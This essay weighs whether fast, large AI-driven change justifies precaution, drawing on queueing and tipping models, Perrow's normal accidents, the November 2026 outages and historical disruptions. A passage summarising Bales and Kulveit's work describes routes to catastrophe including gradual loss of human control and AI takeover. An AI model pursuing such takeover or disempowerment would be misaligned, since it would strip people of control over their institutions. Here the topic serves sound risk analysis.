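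They also warn against measuring the change by the number of users. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of six models on the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two had the top scores on its index of benchmarks. At OpenAI, people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the first half of the year. Habits mattered even at OpenAI, where staff still used ChatGPT as their default AI tool for work for the first few months after the company released its coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

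However, this happened over months, not decades. AI companies are the easiest case, since their staff know the tools well and can test most of the results on a computer, but customers elsewhere are also buying AI quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. This is evidence that people pay for AI, but not that they have reorganised anything around it.

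| What changed | By how much | Time to double or halve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a given benchmark score | 13-fold fall a year | 3.2 months | Roodman and Bye |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 8-fold rise a year | 4 months | Todd |
| Hardware capacity for running agents | 4.6-fold rise in a year | 5.5 months | Epoch AI |
| Papers sent to arXiv | Almost 2-fold rise in two years | 25 months | Boboris |

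arXiv changed far more slowly than the price of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. A legislator who reads about the 13-fold fall in price should not assume that courts or schools face change on that scale. The evidence covers less than two years, so it cannot settle a prediction about decades, but it favours their view that benchmark scores and prices exaggerate the speed of change elsewhere.

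But arXiv also exposes a gap in their argument. Slow adoption protects an organisation from its own mistakes with a new tool, but not from other people's use of that tool. arXiv's moderators did not have to adopt anything for their work to double, because the people submitting papers had adopted AI. A court that bans AI from its offices can still receive twice as many cases from people who draft them with a chatbot. The second premise is therefore most plausible for institutions that must accept whatever the public sends them, and least plausible for those that control their intake, such as a factory deciding when to rebuild its production line.

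### Whether harm grows faster than the change

Even a correct measure of size and speed doesn't show how much harm to expect. Some defenders of precaution treat uncertainty about the change as a further reason for caution. That reasoning works if harm is convex, meaning that each added unit of change does more harm than the one before.

Suppose harm equals the square of the size of a change. A change that is certain to be 2 causes a harm of 4. If the change is equally likely to be 1 or 3, its average is still 2, but the harm is either 1 or 9, which averages 5. Uncertainty about the size of the change has raised the expected harm by a quarter. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average output of any convex function is at least as large as its output for the average input.

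Uncertainty lowers the expected harm if each additional unit of change adds less harm than the one before. For example, if harm is the square root of the change, a certain change of 2 does a harm of 1.41, while an even chance of 1 or 3 gives a slightly lower expected harm of (1 + 1.73) ÷ 2, or 1.37.

The shape of the function also determines whether slowing down helps. Assume that each year's harm depends only on that year's change. If harm is the square of the change, a change of 4 in one year does 16 units of harm, while a change of 2 in each of two years does 8 in total. If harm is the square root of the change, the one-year change does 2 units of harm and the two-year change does 2.83, so making the whole change in one year is better. Sweden switched its traffic from the left to the right side of the road overnight in 1967, because a gradual switch would have caused far more collisions.

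Jensen's inequality also assumes that the average stays the same, which sceptics usually don't have in mind. If someone replaces a certain change of 2 with an even chance of 0 or 2, the average falls to 1 and, under the square function, the expected harm falls from 4 to 2. Doubt about a forecast increases the expected harm only if the change could turn out larger than forecast as well as smaller. The forecasts discussed earlier have erred in both directions, which helps the defender, but those errors were about dates rather than the amount of damage.

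Applying any of this to AI requires a "dose", a quantity whose increase does the harm. It might be computing power, benchmark scores, the number of working hours that AI takes over or the number of papers that reach a moderator. The choice can determine whether harm is convex, with each added unit doing more harm than the last, or concave, with each doing less. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds one point to an AI's ability, and that harm is the square of ability. Going from 1 point to 2 adds a harm of 3, and going from 2 to 3 adds 5, so harm is convex in ability. But if the first step took 90 extra units of computing power, the second took 900, so harm is concave in computing power. From the same facts, a government that caps computing power and one that restricts abilities would draw opposite conclusions about whether each further unit does more or less damage than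 the last.

There is at least a good reason to expect convexity in overloaded institutions. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a paper spends in the system is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If moderators can handle 100 papers a day and 80 arrive, a paper takes an average of 1.2 hours. At 90 a day it takes 2.4 hours and at 95 it takes 4.8, so each doubling of the delay takes a smaller increase in load. At 100 or more, the queue grows without limit.

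Other harms probably level off. Once a chatbot can write a passable school essay, a take-home essay no longer shows what a pupil can do, and a much better chatbot makes this problem only slightly worse. Both kinds of harm occur in society. Convex harm is a reasonable hypothesis about some institutions, but none of the measurements above relates harm to dose, so they don't support assuming it for AI in general.

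### Changing too fast to follow

A convex function describes harm that becomes steeper and steeper. There are also systems that cope well up to a certain speed and collapse above it, even though they could survive each new condition if it came slowly. Scientists call this rate-induced tipping. It is the nearest thing the disruption argument has to a theory of why speed itself is dangerous, and the standard model of it takes one line:

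dx/dt = (x + rt)² − m

Here x is the state of the system, t is time and r is the speed at which outside conditions change. By time t conditions have moved by rt, and to stay in balance x has to fall by the same amount. The number m is the fastest that the system can correct itself. To see how far the system is out of step, define y = x + rt. Its rate of change is that of x plus r, so:

dy/dt = y² − m + r

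If r is less than m, the right-hand side is zero at y = −√(m − r), and the system returns to this value after a small disturbance. If r is greater than m, the right-hand side is always positive, so y can only rise and has no equilibrium.

If m = 1, a system in balance under fixed conditions starts at y = −1. When r = 0.5, y moves to about −0.71 and stays there, so the system follows conditions with a slight lag for as long as they change. When r = 1.5, y rises to infinity in about 3.6 units of time, during which conditions move by about 5.4. At r = 0.5, the same movement takes about 10.7 units of time and does no damage.

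The size of the change also matters. If the fast change stops before conditions have moved by about 4, y is still below 1 and the system recovers by itself. If it stops later, the system keeps moving away even after the change has ended. In this model, the argument's first two premises must both hold for a collapse to occur, since neither a large slow change nor a short fast one causes it.

A well-known physical example comes from Stocker and Schmittner's *Influence of CO2 emission rates on the stability of the thermohaline circulation* (1997), which used a simplified climate model to study the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. When carbon dioxide in the air rose to 750 parts per million within 100 years, the circulation shut down permanently. When it reached the same level more slowly, the circulation only weakened. The result was simulated, not observed, but it shows why some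 climate researchers have proposed limits on the rate of warming as well as on its amount.

The model applies to an institution only if it has some way of working well at every stage of the change. If courts could never function amid cheap, convincing forgeries, slowing their arrival would only postpone the failure. The institution's speed of adaptation must also have a limit, which is plausible wherever adaptation depends on training people or passing laws.

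The most demanding condition is a point of no return, beyond which falling further behind makes it harder to catch up. Without one, faster change only widens the gap. Suppose an institution always corrects its errors in proportion to how far behind it is, so that the gap z follows dz/dt = r − z, where r is the speed of change. At r = 0.5 the gap settles at 0.5. At r = 1.5, the speed that destroyed the system in the standard model, the gap settles at 1.5 and the institution keeps working.

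A moderation system could have a point of no return if overwork made volunteers leave and left more papers for each of those who stayed. The figures from arXiv show a heavier load but no such spiral. The model also treats r as fixed, but arXiv is trying to lower it by reducing the flow of papers while it improves its tools to raise m. To do that, arXiv had to know which flow was overwhelming it, which it could learn by counting papers.

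## Tight coupling and the spread of failure

When arXiv's moderators fall behind, scientists wait longer for papers to appear, but banks and hospitals are unaffected. The disruption argument relies on its third premise, tight coupling, to explain why trouble in one institution would spread to the rest. Sociologists and ecologists studied tightly coupled systems long before most people worried about AI.

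### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow classifies systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. Interactive complexity is high when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot see directly. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault can cause trouble in a part that seems unrelated. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot wait or change order, and there are few substitutes beyond those the designers provided.

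A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it breaks, nobody can stop the water, but everyone understands what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow developed his theory from the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania.

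The accident began when the station lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Closed valves blocked both lines of the backup supply, according to *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the reactor's pipes rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, according to the NRC.

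The operators therefore did not know that the reactor was losing its coolant. Pockets of steam made other readings misleading, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as their training required. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. The small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

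Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one alone, but nobody can work through every combination in advance. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and about 41 billion sets of four. Perrow calls such accidents "normal", meaning rare but unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Adding safety devices does not solve the problem because they can fail too, and the fourth failure at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed one.

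This is probably the best reason a defender of the disruption argument can give for not naming a pathway to harm. An engineer in 1978 could have expected some unforeseen combination of faults to damage a reactor one day without knowing which. But that engineer knew what the harm would be, because the core was full of radioactive material. Perrow wanted to abandon, shrink or redesign only systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. He didn't need to name the pathway because he had named the harm, but defenders of the disruption argument often name neither.

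Perrow's theory also excludes some well-known disasters. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) argues that Chernobyl, Fukushima and the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India were not normal accidents, because managers had neglected safety. He also thinks people foresaw the 2008 financial crisis, although tight coupling helped it spread. In such cases, people needed to act on warnings they already had, most of which were specific.

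A failure that spreads through a plant may still do little harm outside it. The leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have done the same. None did, because other conditions were missing, such as a nearby population with no warning.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a more hopeful conclusion from organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. The researchers credit training, learning from experience and attention to safety at every level.

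The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons forces. As Perrow reports, Sagan found the hopeful theory inadequate because units protected their own interests and often failed to learn from accidents. Perrow isn't a neutral judge, and both sides can cite the record as support, since it contains many near misses but no accidental nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because a plant that has run safely for thirty years may not have had its accident yet. Commercial flying is now very safe, and Perrow concedes that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser.

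The Berkeley researchers' answer may be harder to apply to AI. A crew that lands thousands of aircraft on the same deck can learn from small mistakes, but a company that replaces its AI model every few months has less time to find out how each one fails. Some lessons from the old model may not apply to the new one.

### When links make a system unstable

Robert May, a physicist who turned to ecology, put a related idea into mathematical form in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972). He imagined S components, each of which would return to rest after a disturbance if left alone. C is the share of possible links between them that exist, and s is the typical strength of a link, measured against the speed at which a component corrects itself. If the links are random, and as likely to push a component up as down, a large system almost certainly returns to rest when:

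s × √(SC) < 1

Each component has about SC neighbours. Their effects on it partly cancel, so the combined effect grows with the square root of their number. If the combined effect exceeds the component's ability to correct itself, a small disturbance grows.

In a system with 100 components and a strength of 0.3, each component has about 10 neighbours if a tenth of the possible links exist. The left-hand side is then 0.95, so the system is stable. If a fifth of the links exist, each component has about 20 neighbours, the left-hand side is 1.34 and the system is unstable. The system becomes unstable above about 11 neighbours per component. The individual components haven't changed, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would find no reason for concern.

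Real networks differ from random ones in ways that can protect them. Many links correct each other, as when a higher price for a good leads suppliers to make more of it, which brings the price down again. If the two directions of each link have a correlation of −0.5, the left-hand side halves, falling to 0.67 for the unstable system with 20 neighbours. Compartments also help by stopping trouble in one group of closely linked components from reaching the others, though they don't make the group itself more stable. Perrow recommends such modular designs, citing the American rule that separated ordinary banking from investment banking from the 1930s until 1999.

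Departures from randomness can also make a system less stable. May assumed that pushes partly cancel, but failures mostly push in the same direction. A power cut, for example, usually harms those who depend on the power. Ten links of strength 0.12 with random signs give a combined push of 0.38. If all ten push in the same direction, they add up to 1.2 and the system is unstable.

May's condition can't be calculated for society, because there is no agreed way to count society's components or measure the strength of their links. The condition also covers only whether a small disturbance dies away, and an unstable system may settle into another state that people can live with. The disruption argument can still use May's finding that more links can destabilise a system whose parts all work, which is a reason to ask how AI changes the number and strength of links.

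### How tightly AI binds institutions together

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mir (2026) warns in *Outage Chaos* that society relies too heavily on a few cloud companies, whose computers run other organisations' software. Mir wants antitrust enforcement and rules that make different companies' services work together. The complaint is plausible, but it does not measure coupling, and even exact market shares would not measure it.

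Suppose two ambulance services buy the same AI model from the same company. One uses it to draft letters, which clerks can write themselves for a day if the model fails. The other uses it to send out ambulances and has dismissed its dispatchers. Both count equally toward the company's market share, but only the second is tightly coupled to the model. A useful measure would have to record how many services stop when a provider stops, and how long they need to switch to something else.

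Sharing a provider matters even when it causes no extra failures. Suppose each of 20 hospitals loses its records system on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 systems go down on the same day is effectively zero. If all 20 hospitals rely on one system, the chance is 1 in 100. Each hospital has the same number of outages in both cases, but when all of them fail together there is nowhere to send the patients.

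Some evidence suggests that different parts of society are less tightly coupled than they look. Before 2000, engineers feared that software which stored only the last two digits of the year would fail everywhere at once. They repaired much of it in time, but Perrow notes that many systems still failed, including cash machines, power plants and traffic lights, and that these failures stayed isolated. Perrow, who had spent his career warning about cascades, concluded that the world was not as tightly coupled as many people had thought. He suggests that his theory fits single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, whereas the connections between systems are often loose and leave people many ways around a failure.

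That is encouraging but not conclusive, because engineers had years to prepare for a known date and people everywhere were watching for trouble. Far more computers are also connected now than were then.

### The outages of November 2026

In a more recent case, several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists them. Microsoft's email and office tools failed on 11 November, and two days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, followed the next day by Apple, the hotel company Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA).

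The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the week's failures were linked, although they looked like one cascade. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. None of these explanations involves a failure spreading from one organisation to another.

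The FAA suffered a cascade, but it happened inside one network. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the agency's head told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had installed a router on a faulty fibre-optic line. The combination set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line, which made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. This is close to Perrow's picture, in which two faults interact and a backup spreads the failure, but it doesn't fit his strict definition because there had been warnings. Technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October, and this time one of them forced the installation through even though the device would not configure properly.

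The FAA could also create slack by keeping aircraft on the ground. The operators at Three Mile Island had no similar option, because a reactor core stays hot after it shuts down. The halt lasted more than four hours and caused delays and cancellations for days, but it gave technicians time to find the fault.

AI seems to have played an indirect part in the week's disruption. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and the transport secretary denied that a new AI tool for managing air traffic was connected to the main radar systems (Adam Segal, *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, Council on Foreign Relations). But in the preceding weeks, researchers had used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and organisations rushed to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage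 on this patching. He told Congress that organisations were patching and upgrading at an increasing rate and that people should expect such trouble (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*).

A shared pressure of this kind can produce a cluster of failures without any failure spreading. Suppose outages of this size occur independently, averaging two a week. A week with seven or more would then occur about once in 220 weeks. If hurried patching doubled the average to four, such a week would occur about once in nine. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how doubling the average rate could make an alarming week 24 times as common.

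The outages may have other causes. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment and old technology, and asks whether people now pay more attention to outages. Clayton also mentioned the difficulty of combining equipment from different decades, so the two explanations may both be true. Only the NSA's outage has an official explanation that leads back to AI.

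I count the week as weak evidence for the third premise and somewhat stronger evidence for the second. Flaws in one programming language put many organisations under pressure on the same day, and AI found those flaws faster than some organisations could safely repair them. But the halt in flights did not cause the bank's failure, and most services were back within hours or days. The failures do not show what happens when something everyone needs at once, such as electricity, is gone for a week.

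### Slack and faster repair

AI can also loosen coupling. A company can keep a second model ready in case the first fails, and defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws. Clayton said some large financial institutions were already using AI in this way.

Whether a failure spreads depends on how quickly it affects other systems and how quickly it is repaired. Suppose that a failed system brings down another one every two hours until someone repairs it, and that repairs take three hours. Each failure then causes 1.5 more on average, so the number of failures grows. If AI cuts the repair time to one hour, each failure causes only 0.5 more, and a single fault leads to about two failures in total, including the first. But if AI also makes systems react to each other three times as fast, each failure again causes 1.5 more, despite the faster repairs.

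In the November outages, some of the repairs themselves caused failures. Faster repair helps only if the repair works, and testing it takes time. Using AI may also remove slack that nobody had recorded as slack, for example when a company dismisses the people who could do the work by hand.

Perrow described a dilemma in running systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires quick decisions by someone at the centre who can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, because only they can understand an odd combination of small faults. An AI that monitored every part could perhaps meet both needs. But it would be opaque, so it would add complexity that no operator understands.

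### Harm that builds up

Outages are sudden and usually temporary, so tight coupling alone doesn't explain how disruption could cause irreversible harm. Three recent accounts fill that gap by describing how slower disruptions could add up to something permanent.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. In the decisive version, which Kasirzadeh considers the conventional view, a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability, wear down society's resilience until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

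Suppose society has a reserve of 10 units, each disruption uses up 2, and society recovers 1.5 before the next one arrives. After 12 disruptions the reserve is down to 4, and a shock of 5, which society could have survived at the start, is now fatal. If disruptions came half as often, society would recover fully each time. The account therefore depends on a version of the argument's second premise, that disruptions arrive faster than people recover from them. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical threshold.

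Bales (2025) gives a more detailed threat model in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI pursues its goals without limit. Under these assumptions, he argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will make each other much worse, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe.

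Most of the weight rests on the second claim. Bales argues that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others, and he describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from the harms, so those with the power to act have less reason to.
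- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

From there he sees three routes to catastrophe: an extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control, and a takeover by AI systems that a healthier society could have resisted. He argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately excludes cases in which harms offset each other, such as a dramatic accident that leads to better regulation, so his model cannot show how likely catastrophe is.

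*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, also describes a gradual loss of control, which could happen without any machine breaking down or rebelling. They argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to serve people. A company or country that refuses to replace people may lose to one that does, so competition pushes them all to do it. Flint also noted that courts and markets need people, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might be unable to reverse the change.

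| Account | What drives the harm | What it leaves open | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms that wear down resilience | The final shock | Societies recover from each new disruption as quickly as before |
| Bales | Named harms that weaken the response to one another | Which of three routes follows | Early harms lead to reforms that limit later ones |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition that rewards replacing people | When people lose their influence | People keep their influence after institutions stop needing their work |

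Kasirzadeh comes closest to making the disruption argument work. She describes a general mechanism in which any of several harms could wear down resilience until almost any shock could cause collapse. A defender of the argument who adopts this account still doesn't need to predict the shock, but does need evidence that resilience is falling.

The other two accounts mostly replace the argument, because they specify causes, steps and conditions, which makes them threat models even without a malicious actor. They also don't need the third premise in the form given here. Bales assumes that people can still keep up with events well enough to respond. In gradual disempowerment, people may have decades to intervene, but those with the power to do so have little reason to.

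The right precaution depends on which account one accepts. The member of parliament who voted for a year's delay without a pathway in mind could cite Kasirzadeh, but would then have to show that a year is long enough for schools and courts to recover some of their reserve. Gradual disempowerment would be a poor reason for the same vote, because the competition that drives it would resume after the year ended.

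## What earlier disruptions and earlier precautions show

The fourth premise of the disruption argument is that large, fast changes to an interdependent society carry a serious risk of irreversible harm. Flint supported a similar claim with a single trend over ten thousand years. Particular cases test the premise better because we can ask who suffered, for how long, and whether anyone at the time could have explained why.

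Four cases often come up in discussions of AI: the adoption of farming, the Columbian exchange (the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492), the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. People remember these cases partly for the harm they did, so they are not a fair sample. A list that included vaccination or mobile phones would look less alarming.

### Four large changes

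| Change | Speed | Who suffered most | Was the harm reversible? | Could contemporaries name the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | About 1 km a year across Europe | Early farmers | Yes, over thousands of years | No |
| Columbian exchange | Most deaths within about a century | Indigenous Americans | Only in part | Conquest, yes; disease, hardly |
| Industrial Revolution | Several decades | Hand workers and the urban poor | Low wages, yes; warming, very slowly | Low wages, yes; warming, no |
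| Nuclear weapons | Under seven years from discovery to use | People in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Not for the dead; the knowledge remains | The blast, yes; nuclear winter, no |

Farming spread very slowly. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) tracked it using radiocarbon dates from 735 early sites. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* puts its advance at 0.9 to 1.0 kilometres a year across the Near East and Europe, and about half that in Scandinavia. At the faster rate, farming spread roughly 25 kilometres in a generation.

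Early farmers tended to be shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, which usually indicates poor food or illness in childhood. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses from several continents. In South Asia, men lost about 9 centimetres, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives famine, a narrower diet and the infections that came with settled villages as likely causes. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, describes a recovery that took 6,000 years. The pattern has many regional exceptions, though, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* also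 associates farming with a population boom, so the population grew even though many people lived less well.

Farming suggests that disruption can be dangerous even when it is slow. Societies had hundreds of generations to respond, and the harm still lasted for millennia. Going back would have been hard, since hunting could not have fed the larger population.

The Columbian exchange comes closest to what defenders of the argument fear. Smallpox reached Hispaniola by 1518 and Mexico in 1520. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that the population had fallen by about 90 per cent by 1600, though other estimates vary widely. Populations later recovered in many places, but lost languages and states did not. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas denounced the massacres and forced labour in the 1540s, so people at the time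 could identify that part of the mechanism. But nobody knew what caused smallpox or why it killed so many more Americans than Europeans.

Two generations of British workers gained little from early industrialization. The economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that the living standard of an average working-class family rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen, another economic historian, found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. In the largest provincial cities, life expectancy at birth in the 1830s was around 30, about ten years below the national figure. Wages grew much faster after the middle of the century.

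Workers in the Industrial Revolution could easily say what was hurting them. MIT Technology Review's *Fearsome Machines* (2017) points out that the Luddites, who smashed textile machines from 1811, wanted better pay and conditions, and that their stocking frames had existed since the 1600s. But no one in 1811 could have known that burning coal would warm the planet, an effect the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first calculated in 1896.

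Nuclear weapons were the fastest of the four. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and by the end of 1945 two bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. Physicists understood the explosion beforehand, and some predicted an arms race. They did not foresee nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Scientists first described it in the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads.

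In every case, people at the time missed at least one of the gravest harms or dangers. This is good evidence for the defender's claim that the absence of a known pathway is no reassurance. The cases support the fourth premise itself less well, because only the Columbian exchange destroyed whole societies, and the slowest of the four changes did harm for the longest time.

### Which history applies to AI

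To estimate a probability from such cases, one must first decide which past events resemble AI. Every event belongs to many classes, and disasters are more common in some than in others, so the estimate depends on which class is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, an insurer estimating the lifespan of a smoker who runs marathons would get one answer from the records of smokers and another from the records of marathon runners.

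*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to fifty years of computing in its continuity with what came before. Each comparison may be apt, but few people would apply the same precautions to personal computers as to nuclear weapons. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) considers two possibilities. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, it will change economies, armies and politics, but probably gradually. If it replaces human labour in most fields, the closest precedents are the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Choosing between these possibilities requires predicting what AI will do, but the disruption argument was supposed to work for people who distrust such predictions.

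The choice can change the answer enormously. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies in 2005, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. None has permanently crippled humanity. A simple formula for estimating a probability from a short record, Laplace's rule of succession, is:

(disasters + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

With no disasters in 24 cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of disaster in the next case at 1 in 26, or about 4 per cent. If AI instead resembles the arrival of a more capable group, and eight out of ten such arrivals destroyed the society already there, the rule gives 9 in 12, or 75 per cent. The eight and the ten are invented for illustration.

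Lipsey and his colleagues also list the three-masted sailing ship, which took Columbus across the Atlantic. Humanity survived the voyages it made possible but the societies of Hispaniola did not, so whether the ship counts as a harmless technology or a catastrophe depends on whose survival is the test.

AI is comparable to the arrival of a more capable group, such as Europeans in the Americas, only if it will act like a group with its own aims and the means to displace people. Someone who uses this comparison to defend precautions has therefore already adopted part of a threat model. The comparison is also weaker evidence about intelligence than it seems, because disease caused a large share of the deaths in the Americas.

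### What survivors can learn

If some earlier change had ended humanity, nobody would be left to record it. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by those who came through it. Suppose 1,000 planets each go through four great changes, and each change has a 20 per cent chance of wiping out the inhabitants. The inhabitants of about 410 planets survive all four. Historians on each of those planets find no fatal change in their own past, just as they would if the chance had been zero.

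Survival may still be evidence of safety. Suppose someone at first thinks it equally likely that great changes carry this 20 per cent risk or no risk. The chance of surviving four of them is 41 per cent if the risk is real and 100 per cent if it is not, so the survivor should raise the probability of "no risk" from 50 to 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is legitimate, because nobody could have observed the other outcome.

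Survivorship bias also hides only the changes that killed everyone. A disaster that killed half of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, and written history records no disaster on that scale. If great changes often came close to ending humanity, we would expect a few such disasters, unless the danger is all or nothing. So survivorship bias makes history less reassuring, but it isn't evidence of danger.

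### Human power and existential risk

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint places AI in the class of all increases in human power, rather than comparing it with particular technologies, and links such increases to growing existential risk. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern well, since no government before 1945 could have endangered the whole species.

But his trend relates risk to how much power people have, not to how quickly they gained it. Power grew slowly for most of the ten thousand years he considers. If power is dangerous at any speed, a delay postpones the danger without reducing it, unless people use the time to become wiser. The evidence that speed adds to the risk comes mainly from one case, nuclear weapons. Flint's exceptions, the rapid gains in power that made people safer, probably include the ability to find and deflect asteroids, though the risk from asteroids was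 already small.

The same growth in power has done immense good. Around 1800, about four in ten children died before age five, and about one in 27 do today. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Over two centuries, the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from roughly three quarters to about a tenth, and famines kill a far smaller share of the population than they did in the nineteenth century.

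Flint could accept all of this, because an average can improve while the worst case gets worse. Suppose a new power saves 10 million lives a year but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 8 million lives a year, slightly less than the gain. If the chance is 1 in 500, the expected loss is 16 million, more than the gain. Eighty years of experience would not be enough to distinguish these two cases, because the chance of getting through eighty years without a catastrophe is 92 per cent at the lower risk and 85 per cent at the higher one.

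History therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument needs. Large changes often do lasting harm to some people, frequently in ways nobody foresaw, but irreversible harm to humanity as a whole has no precedent. It could still happen, and nuclear weapons have made it easier to imagine how.

### How often precaution is a false alarm

Governments have often been too slow to act on warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, first published in 2001, covers 14 hazards. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and the first credible warning about asbestos from 1898. Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The agency attributes such delays partly to the fact that those who pay for a precaution know who they are and pay soon, whereas the harm from doing nothing comes later and spreads more widely.

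The European Environment Agency chose these cases because governments had acted too late, so they can't show how often warnings turn out to be right. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. The agency acknowledged the gap and tried to fill it in a second volume in 2013.

For that volume, Hansen and Tickner wrote *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. For each case they consulted international scientific reviews first, then national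 ones, and individual studies only if there was no review.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| A precaution that could create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
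| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

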